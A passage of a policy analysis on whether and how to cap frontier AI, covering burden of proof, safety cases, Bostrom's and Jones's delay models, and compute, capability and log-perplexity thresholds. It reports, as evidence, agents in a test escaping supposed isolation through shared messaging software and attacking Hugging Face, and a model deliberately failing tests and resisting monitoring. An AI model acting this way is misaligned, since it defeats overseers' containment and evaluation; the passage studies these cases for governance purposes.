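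Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registering frontier models, paying for independent risk assessments, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

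A capability cap is a substantive rule, so campaigners can't use Casper and colleagues' argument to justify one. The argument even gives opponents a respectable reason to ask for a delay. But it undercuts anyone who opposes a cap for lack of evidence and then opposes the reporting rules that would supply that evidence.

By July 2025 the two sides wanted many of the same things. Bommasani and a larger group, including Narayanan, acknowledged that industries had abused calls for evidence, and this time they listed their ties to companies. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, track harm after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also recommended agreeing in advance which findings would trigger which responses. This would help with AI limits, because someone who expects dangerous self-improvement next year and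 someone who thinks it will never happen could both accept a rule to stop training if specified signs of it appear.

The economist Alan Randall has a general rule that fits this common ground. He says the strength of a remedy should match the strength of the evidence and the size of the threat. He would also accept weaker evidence for a remedy that is likely to teach people more about the danger. On that view, a few worrying test results are enough to justify mandatory incident reports, but a ten-year stop on new frontier models needs much stronger evidence.

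Casper and colleagues underestimate the burden of registration, which they call "practically negligible" compared with the risks of AI. That may be true of one form, but fifteen separate duties could take up a good deal of a small developer's time, so regulators should keep the heavier ones for companies near the frontier.

### Who carries the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Developers can go ahead if campaigners must prove danger, but have to wait if they must prove safety themselves. European law uses both arrangements. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities taking a precaution may also make a producer prove that its product is safe, but they must decide this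 case by case.

There are good reasons to treat frontier AI more like a medicine, whose maker must show that it is safe before selling it, than like a toaster. The developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. A company that may sell anything until someone proves it dangerous also has a reason not to look for danger. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report design faults by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the messages in court.

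A safety case is one way to put the burden of proof on the developer. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long written them. The operator makes an overall claim, breaks it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. A regulator looks for the weakest part and may refuse permission if the argument fails.

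Suppose OpenAI had needed an approved safety case before it ran the hacking tests of July 2026. It might have claimed that its agents could not harm outsiders because they could not reach other companies' servers or communicate with one another, and because staff would quickly stop any that tried. A regulator could then have sent experts to look for ways the agents could get out. The experts might have missed the shared software that the agents used to pass messages, but OpenAI would have had to defend its claim that the agents were isolated before it ran the tests that disproved it. Without a safety case, an official who wanted to stop the tests would have had to find the flaw herself.

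The burden of proof grows as models become more capable. The developer of a weak model can argue that it is incapable of serious harm. OpenAI can't argue this for Astra, whose hacking capability it rates "Critical". It would have to argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model has no tendency to cause harm. Both claims are harder to defend because Astra is harder to monitor and often suspects that it is being tested. A safety case requirement could therefore work as a ban on the most capable systems if no developer could write a convincing case, even if legislators never set a maximum level of capability.

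Developers could also write long, one-sided safety cases, since they choose which evidence to include. The regulator therefore needs access to unfavourable results and staff who can understand them. It also has to define "safe enough" before the developer starts writing. The 2023 letter called for systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction. A developer might meet that standard if it means that no serious doubt remains about a particular danger, but no developer could if it means that nobody can imagine the system causing harm.

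The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri proposes sharing the burden of proof. Those who want to regulate an activity would give some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and those who want to carry it out would provide information about it to get approval. For AI, campaigners would have to describe a realistic path to disaster, and the developer would then have to show that its system is unlikely to take it. This is fairer than putting the whole burden on one side, because each side has to prove something it can investigate.

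### Asking for too much proof or too little

One mistake is to ask for proof that can come only after a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues report that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. A record of safe AI releases could mislead people in the same way, particularly if each new model has abilities earlier ones lacked. Anyone who rejects near misses, simulations and known mechanisms as evidence should say what else could convince them before people die. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway note that early studies of the ozone hole and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and that these predictions led scientists to look for it.

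The opposite mistake is to accept any imaginable harm as grounds for a limit. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a precautionary rule that excludes every option with any chance of a sufficiently bad outcome. Taken literally, the rule would leave a government with no options. It would exclude building advanced AI, but also capping it, because a cap has some chance of ending in war or of preventing people from stopping a plague.

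Statisticians call a false alarm a type I error and a missed danger a type II error. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms, since a false claim can mislead other researchers for years. Regulators may reasonably take more care to avoid missed dangers. Computer users do the same when they choose antivirus software that sometimes blocks a harmless program over software that lets a virus through, though they wouldn't keep software that blocked everything. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. An unnecessary audit might delay a model by a few weeks, while an unnecessary ten-year ban could deprive people of treatments they needed.

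A limit on AI has enough proof behind it when its supporters can show a realistic path to serious harm and the limit's own dangers would not rule it out by the same standard. The stricter the limit, the stronger their evidence must be.

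## Compare what waiting costs with what it buys

A realistic path to disaster is a reason to consider a limit, but people also lose something when a useful technology arrives late. A delay is worth its price if

**fall in the chance of catastrophe × what the catastrophe would destroy > benefits people forgo while they wait**

The calculation starts with how much waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe. If an AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone today and would have a 9% chance after a year of safety work, waiting that year reduces the risk by one percentage point, not ten.

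How much waiting lowers the chance of harm depends on how people use the time. OpenAI's short pause before the Hugging Face attack achieved very little, because its agents were soon misusing the replacement software too.

The catastrophe could take the lives of everyone now alive, or those lives and the lives of everyone who would have been born later. Delaying a system forgoes only the benefits that require it.

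### A break-even example

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, as an illustration that counts only lives, that a more capable AI would prevent all of those deaths and that a catastrophe would kill everyone. Delaying the AI by a year would then result in 60 million deaths that it could have prevented. To save as many lives on average, the delay must cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points, because 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million. If the AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.075 points would be enough.

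*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The United Nations estimated the world's population at about 8.2 billion in 2024, so the share of people who die each year is still close to the 0.75% obtained from the rounded figures.

Delaying AI could lead to deaths it would have helped prevent, even though nobody expects it to prevent every death. Because new treatments take years to get through clinical trials, those deaths would come later, but they would still happen. If a cure would take ten years to reach patients, a one-year delay means it takes eleven, and the patients it would have saved in that extra year die.

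Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even point, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while a catastrophe would also kill children. Suppose AI would give each of the 60 million people who die in a year another ten years. A year's delay would then lose 600 million years of life. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so extinction would lose about 320 billion years, and the delay would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.19 percentage points. If AI would stop ageing, an 80-year-old who died just before it arrived would lose as long a future as a child would, and the break-even point would return to about 0.75 percentage points.

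Counting future generations changes the answer far more. *Full speed ahead!*, by the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, quotes Nick Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk, the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, by one millionth of one percentage point is worth more than 100 million lives. At that rate, a year's delay would need to lower the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point to make up for 60 million deaths.

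For someone who counts future people this way, the main danger of waiting is that a nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity before AI can help prevent it. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year, and AI would remove it, a year's delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021) used this approach in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* and was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

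The benefit of waiting also depends on whether a rival might launch first. Suppose a year's delay would let a developer cut its system's risk from 10% to 8%. If there is a one-in-four chance that a careless rival launches first with a 15% risk, the average risk after the delay is 9.75%, only a quarter of a point lower than without it. If the rival has an even chance of being first, the average rises to 11.5%, and the delay makes everyone less safe.

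### Bostrom's timing model

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, leaving aside future generations. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left on average. He assumes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

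This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so the more useful part of the paper is about how long to wait. Bostrom assumes that the same share of people, *m*₀, dies each year before the launch, and a smaller share, *m*₁, each year after it. The chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate, *r*, as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the most years of life is

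***t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]**

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people gain nothing by waiting.

The formula is close to the break-even rule above. People should wait as long as another year of safety work lowers the risk by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived a launch. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by about 2 percentage points. Bostrom sets *m*₀, the share of people who would die in a year of waiting, at 1/40, or 2.5%. Four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, which is about 2% of all people. The reduction in risk and the added deaths nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

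As safety progress gets faster, the best wait can first lengthen and then shorten. With a starting risk of 20%, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting reduces the risk so little. They should wait 2.6 years if it falls by 50% a year, but only 1.3 years if it falls by 90%, because the safety work is soon done.

The eight-month answer is fragile, as a few changes to Bostrom's assumptions show.

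| Assumption (risk starts at 20% and falls 10% a year) | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's simplest version | 8 months |
| People value each future year of life 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| The same 3% discount, but life after the launch is twice as good | None |
| Superintelligence raises life expectancy from 40 years to 60, not 1,400 | 10.8 years |
| 0.75% of people die each year before the launch, not 2.5% | 11.4 years |
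| People give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations | 11 years |

Bostrom calculated the effects of the discount and of a better life. A reader commenting on the GreaterWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated the effect of giving up 10% of life expectancy. The 10.8 and 11.4 years come from changing one number in Bostrom's formula.

The 2.5% annual death rate is more than three times the real figure. Bostrom uses it because, held constant, it gives people 40 more years on average. But most people die late in life, so he greatly overestimates how many of the people now alive would die during a short delay. Their death rate would rise as they aged, which would bring the best wait somewhat below 11.4 years, but not back to eight months.

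### Why Bostrom would pause late

In a more detailed version, Bostrom divides the wait into two parts. The first is the time before developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The second is a pause between building AGI and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the real system. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% after that.

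If AGI already existed and began with a 20% risk, the best pause in this scenario would be 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 10%. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means developing AGI quickly and then taking time before releasing it.

This argument supports a conditional threshold over a low fixed cap, because under the threshold a developer could build the system but would have to test it before release.

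But Bostrom assumed the burst of safety progress rather than measuring it, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra is some reason to doubt it. OpenAI had the finished model to study and found it harder to monitor than earlier ones. Waiting until a system is finished before pausing may also be unsafe. In Bostrom's model the danger comes when a developer launches the system, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a more capable system could do irreparable damage before its release, developers would need to pause before they finished building it.

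Bostrom concedes that conditions outside the AI project might also change before launch. Near-AGI systems could spread biological weapons or make war more likely, which would be a reason to launch sooner. If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait, which would be a reason to wait longer.

### Objections to counting years of life

Many critics object to the question Bostrom chose. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit replied that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an early launch, and that he had set aside the wish for humanity to continue, possibly for later work. He describes the paper's scope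 accurately, but that scope excludes one of the main reasons people fear extinction.

Another commenter imagined earlier generations following the same reasoning. If each had gambled everyone's future on a slim chance of immortality, humanity would probably have died out long ago. A defender of Bostrom replied that people act as if they care much more about living relatives than about distant descendants. He cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. But people can care more about their parents than about people in the year 3000 without being willing to risk everything for longer lives. In the table, giving up a tenth of life expectancy is enough to lengthen the wait from months to years.

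Average life expectancy also doesn't show who gains. If superintelligence extended only the lives of 3,000 billionaires, the average would hardly change, and few people would accept a serious risk of death for their sake. Even if everyone could have life-extending treatment, an 80-year-old with cancer would have much more reason to hurry than a healthy 20-year-old. Bostrom accepts that their interests conflict. He thinks giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, since old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

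One reader compared the 97% result to a plan to kill 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. The plan would raise average life expectancy by as much as Bostrom's gamble, yet most people would find it monstrous. Bostrom replied that he had shown only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. Both points are fair, but they also mean that the 97% result doesn't show how much risk society ought to accept.

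The paper leaves out some outcomes that could change the answer in either direction. Several readers feared a few people with obedient superintelligence could trap everyone else in servitude, which might be worse than death. Others thought medical research with narrower AI might extend lives without the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom tested what would happen if death rates fell before superintelligence was launched, but he did not estimate how likely that was.

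Haggstrom objects most strongly to the lack of any discussion of consent. He thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of extinction. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He cites no survey to support his guess about what people would refuse. Still, a patient may decline an operation that would raise her life expectancy, and a surgeon would be wrong to operate anyway, even if he had calculated the benefit correctly.

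### Jones on growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, measures the benefits of AI mainly in income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks under what conditions people should continue or stop rapid AI progress. In his simplest model, a planner decides how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow faster but has the same chance of causing extinction each year. Turning the AI off stops both the growth and the danger.

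The planner should keep the AI running as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk of extinction is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years' worth of spending. Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. The ratio is 10, so if people value a year of life at six times their yearly spending, the growth is worth the risk at first. But as people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money, so at some point the planner should stop running the AI.

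How long the planner should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of income makes people equally better off (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1), the planner should run the AI for 40 years. People would then be 55 times richer, but they would have faced a 33% chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster (a coefficient of 2), as economists often assume, the planner should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. The technology is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from an assumption about how much people would enjoy being much richer than almost anyone is today.

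Bostrom notes that Jones's planner would tolerate much more risk if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. More money makes little difference to people who already have enough of it, but another year of healthy life may be worth nearly as much to them as the one before. The strongest argument against a long delay is therefore the medical benefit of AI rather than the economic benefit.

Jones's simple model leaves out the possibility of using a pause to make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension*, added safety progress and growth from other sources. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. With the corrected code, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* points to another large assumption, that society can make one collective decision about AI. In practice,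 companies and governments can't count on others stopping when they do.

### How much safety is worth in money

In a follow-up, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) sets growth aside and asks how much people should pay to reduce the danger. He starts from the $10 million that US policymakers assign to a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger would arrive within two decades, it could justify spending 5% of national output each year, provided the spending was effective enough.

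He also compares AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a roughly 0.3% risk of death. The comparison helps judge whether a sum is absurdly large, but doctors could count Covid deaths, while estimates of the AI risk come from expert opinion.

In most of the scenarios Jones tested, spending at least 1% of output a year to reduce the risk was justified even if future generations were given no weight. The best amount varied widely. In the investment newsletter *Preventing the Terminator Scenario*, Klement reports that the best amount was 5.9% of output if the spending removed only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also valued the lives of their children and grandchildren.

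Jones's prices also help in judging a delay. Suppose a year's delay cost Americans 1% of one year's output, a little under $1,000 each. At $10 million a life, the delay would break even if it reduced each person's risk of death by about 0.01 percentage points, far less than the 0.75 points in the example where AI would prevent every death. The required reduction would be larger if the lost growth never came back.

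The follow-up doesn't show that anyone should limit AI, because money can also buy safety research while development continues. If spending 1% of output on better monitoring would lower the risk as much as a year's delay, most people would prefer the spending. A delay makes more sense when researchers have enough money but not enough time.

### Keeping the choice open

People who delay AI can still decide to go ahead next year, but nobody can undo extinction. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more. This benefit can make a delay worthwhile even if the system becomes no safer, as long as people learn something that could change their decision.

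For illustration, suppose a new system is equally likely to have a 2% or a 30% chance of killing everyone, and a year of testing would reveal which. Launching now carries an average risk of 16%, or 1.28 billion expected deaths. Suppose also that if testing reveals the higher risk, the developer needs ten more years to reduce it to 2%. Even if AI would have prevented all of the 60 million deaths that occur each year, testing first leads to 520 million expected deaths, including those from the remaining 2% risk. That is about 760 million fewer than launching now.

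Real tests are imperfect. In one version of Bostrom's model, a dangerous system is likely to fail a test but can pass by luck. The tests still help, but they don't always lengthen the wait. In one scenario they raise the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, because people can release a system sooner when it keeps passing. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results. A company that has already promised customers a release date may benefit little from a year of testing.

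A long delay can also become hard to end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, officials may decide "not today", and their successors may decide the same. The officials usually won't be very old or very ill, so waiting will harm them less than it harms many of the people they represent.

The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on who does the pausing. If a leading company pauses to run extra tests, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks an international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because nobody outside it could continue the work.

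Even a small chance that a delay becomes a long ban can add a lot to its average length. If a one-year delay has a 5% chance of turning into a 50-year ban, its average length is almost three and a half years. In the example where AI would prevent every death, this raises the break-even point from 0.75 to about 2.6 percentage points, unless people use the extra years to make AI safer. This is a reason to write an exit condition into a limit from the start. Still, keeping a limit too long is a less serious mistake than allowing extinction, because a later generation can repeal a ban but extinction is permanent.

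### The interests of AI systems

All these calculations count only benefits and harms to people. AI systems might one day have interests too, if they can suffer or enjoy anything. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare* describes an argument by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims (2025) that safety and welfare can conflict: confining, deceiving or altering a system may protect people but would be ethically troubling if the system could be wronged. A limit could spare such systems from mistreatment by postponing their creation until people know how to treat them, or it could prevent good lives from beginning. It could also mean more years of intrusive experiments on existing systems. Nobody knows how to quantify these effects, so they can't settle whether a delay would do more good than harm, but they are a reason to study AI welfare during a delay.

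### How the comparison goes wrong

A delay is responsible only for the deaths that the delayed AI would have prevented and a weaker system could not have. Opponents of a delay often blame it for every death that occurs while it lasts. Someone who says a pause would kill 60 million people a year is assuming that the next model would prevent every death.

A six-month pause might barely lower even a large risk if companies then resume the same work with the same methods. Supporters sometimes credit a delay with removing the whole danger. They should say which experiments people would run during the pause and how they would respond to bad results.

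Exact figures can also make a guess look like a finding. Bostrom's tables give waiting times to a tenth of a year, but nobody has measured the starting risk or how fast safety research reduces it. He advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. The models are more useful for finding which assumptions change the decision. If a delay is worthwhile at every plausible death rate and every plausible pace of safety research, people can support it without agreeing on the exact risk. If it is worthwhile only when research goes unusually well, its supporters should offer some evidence that research will go that well.

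A delay is worthwhile when its supporters can say how people will use the time, give good reason to think this will make a specific catastrophe less likely, and show that the reduction in risk outweighs the benefits that only the delayed system could have provided.

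## Choose what to measure and where to set the limit

Once people decide that a limit is worth its drawbacks, they need a way to tell when a developer has reached it. A law against "dangerous AI" would leave each company to judge whether its own model was dangerous. Lawmakers and companies have mostly considered measuring three things instead: the computation a developer uses to train a model, what the model can do in tests, and how well it predicts text.

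Companies normally try to make their models look as strong as possible, but a cap would also give a company close to it a reason to make a strong model look weak. A measure that has worked for years for comparing models could therefore stop working once a limit depends on it.

### Training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million.

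A developer that passes either threshold takes on duties, such as notifying the European Commission or publishing a safety framework. If it meets them, it can still train a model ten times bigger.

Frontier training runs are already well above these thresholds. If training GPT-6 Astra used 100,000 chips for five months, in line with William Fithian's estimate, and each chip averaged 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the total was about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That would be 130 times the European threshold, 13 times the Californian one, and slightly above the maximum that Anthony Aguirre would allow.

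Compute has advantages as a measure. A developer can estimate it before training starts, the unit is the same for every company, and the total doesn't depend on how the model performs in tests. But the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year, because researchers find better training methods. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years, so a fixed cap would allow much stronger models than intended. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but it would then apply to smaller and smaller developers.

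A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

Training compute also leaves out the computation used to run a model. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning can solve problems it would get wrong if it had to answer immediately, and its owner can run thousands of copies together. Aguirre's separate cap on running speed is meant to cover part of this gap.

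Developers could also stay under a compute cap by training a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability using little compute. Or they could start from a finished model and add their own training. SB 53 addresses the second method by counting later training towards the compute total.

These faults matter less when the threshold only requires testing and reporting, because a developer caught by mistake loses some staff time. A cap with the same faults could block a harmless model or let through a dangerous one that was cheap to train.

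### Tested capabilities

Regulators could instead limit the danger itself. In 2024, AI governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two ways of doing so. A risk threshold is the most danger a model may add, such as a one-percentage-point increase in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. A capability threshold is an ability that is too dangerous without further safeguards, such as breaking into well-protected systems unaided.

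"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds but too hard to evaluate reliably. It advises companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

The laboratory trial with novices shows how hard it is to estimate risk, since its results did not establish whether AI had helped them at all. Even with a clear result, a regulator estimating the risk would also need to know how many people want to make a dangerous virus, how many could get the materials, and how many the police would catch.

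Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model whose capability is rated "High" in an area such as hacking needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra was released despite its "Critical" rating for hacking, so the rating made release conditional on safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided whether they were adequate.

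Capability tests measure something closer to the harm than compute is, but testers can only look for abilities they have thought of. Tests also go out of date. Jakub Pachocki points out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks used in the days of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A cap set as a score on one named test might mean little a few years later.

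A low score can also understate what a model can do. The model might have succeeded with better tools or more attempts, and a company that wanted to stay under a cap would have no reason to provide them. Models can also fail on purpose, as Astra did when testers told it to avoid detection. So outside testers need enough time, and permission to retrain the model on the task, before anyone treats its failure as evidence that it can't succeed. Apollo's three days with Astra would not be enough for such a decision.

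### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that does not require guessing which abilities will appear next. It comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text by training on a huge collection of it. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities mostly arise during this stage, and that the further training and prompting developers use afterwards bring out particular skills the model already has.

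Models predict text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a long text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results with the sign reversed:

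**log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)**

Here *N* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would score 0. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the log-perplexity gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

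The text has to be new to the model, because otherwise the model could have memorised the answers. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI uses code from its internal codebase that it keeps out of training. The table gives the values OpenAI published and the perplexities calculated from them using the natural logarithm.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
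| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Solving open mathematics problems |
| Forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of 2.7, which means its uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. The model that began solving open problems had a perplexity of 2.1. That drop looks small compared with the change in what the models could do.

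Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models and look for flaws in their safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models.

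PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. He forecast that new abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he did not propose that range as the cap.

The proposal has an important advantage over a compute cap, because log-perplexity falls when researchers find a training method that gets a better model from the same chips, while the FLOP total stays the same. This is true even if an AI system invents the method, so the measure still works if AI takes over more of the research. Developers can also check log-perplexity during training and stop the run if it reaches the limit. Pachocki includes an exit condition too, but someone still has to define the milestone precisely enough for people to agree on whether a company has reached it.

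### Whether a score predicts abilities

Pachocki concedes that log-perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. He values it because new abilities have tended to appear as it fell. But Eliezer Yudkowsky points out, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody predicted which ability would appear at which score.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) broadly welcomes the proposal but doubts that the lower score caused the leap in mathematics. Many things about OpenAI's models improved over the same period, so the leap may have had another cause. Three or four abilities matched to scores after the fact are weak evidence for forecasting the next one. The next fall in log-perplexity could bring nothing alarming, or a dangerous ability could appear well before the score reaches 0.70.

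His larger objection is that log-perplexity covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture". OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. OpenAI's models became far more useful in that time, mainly because the company trained them to reason and improved other post-training. If governments had capped log-perplexity in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's score, they might still have allowed most of that progress.

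Pachocki includes this in his own caveats, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. He could still argue that later training only draws out abilities that pretraining has already created, so a cap on pretraining would eventually limit the gains from later training too. But nobody knows how much a developer can draw out of an existing model. A company that reached the limit could move its researchers and chips to later training and keep making its models more capable for years.

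PYMNTS also reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers, who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematical argument for this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* early in the year, before Pachocki made his proposal. They prove that if a common kind of language model can copy one pattern of zeros and ones confidently and correctly at any length, there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. When they tested a string of zeros with a single one at the end, the model became less likely to copy the final digit as the string got longer, while its average score barely worsened.

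Log-perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can hide a single serious mistake. Suppose a model reads 10,000 tokens and at one point gives the right token a probability of one in a million. That error adds about 0.0014 to its log-perplexity. A regulator would not notice it in the score, even if the token determined whether a program deleted a hospital's records.

Their second result is that a more accurate model can get a worse score if it is overconfident. On their simplified formula, where lower is better, a model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident scores 0.61. One that is right 80% of the time but always 99% confident scores 0.93, because the formula heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A worse score makes it easier to pass under a cap, so a developer might pass simply by making its model overconfident.

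Veličković and colleagues also trained a small model to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They used strings of up to 16 digits and saved a copy of the model after every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, copies with lower log-perplexity were nearly always more accurate (a correlation of −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the highest log-perplexities.

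These were toy tasks, and the paper is about choosing the better of two models, not about limiting their capability. The results do not refute the pattern OpenAI found in its own large models on ordinary code, and Raschka finds it fascinating how well log-perplexity still matches people's experience of using the models. But the results do suggest that log-perplexity is least reliable on work unlike anything in the training data. Some of the abilities people most want to detect early may involve such work.

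Pachocki also notes that nobody knows the lowest possible score, or floor. Some of any text is unpredictable, so no model will reach 0. If the floor is 0.60, a model that goes from 0.76 to 0.70 has removed more than a third of the error that can be removed, but the same drop removes only about an eighth if the floor is 0.30. He expects small improvements near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so limits spaced 0.05 apart would not mark equal steps in ability.

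### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit needs scores that mean the same thing at every company. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how each company splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and each model's negative log probabilities add up to 800. The model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 900 scores 0.89 and appears weaker.

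Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, raised this problem but "fully" supports OpenAI's decision to publish. His full statement, which thezvi reproduces, is much friendlier than PYMNTS suggests by presenting him as a critic alongside the DeepMind researchers. He reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies can compare scores directly because they split text the same way and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test. For other companies, he suggests measuring error per byte of text, since a file has the same number of bytes whichever model processes it.

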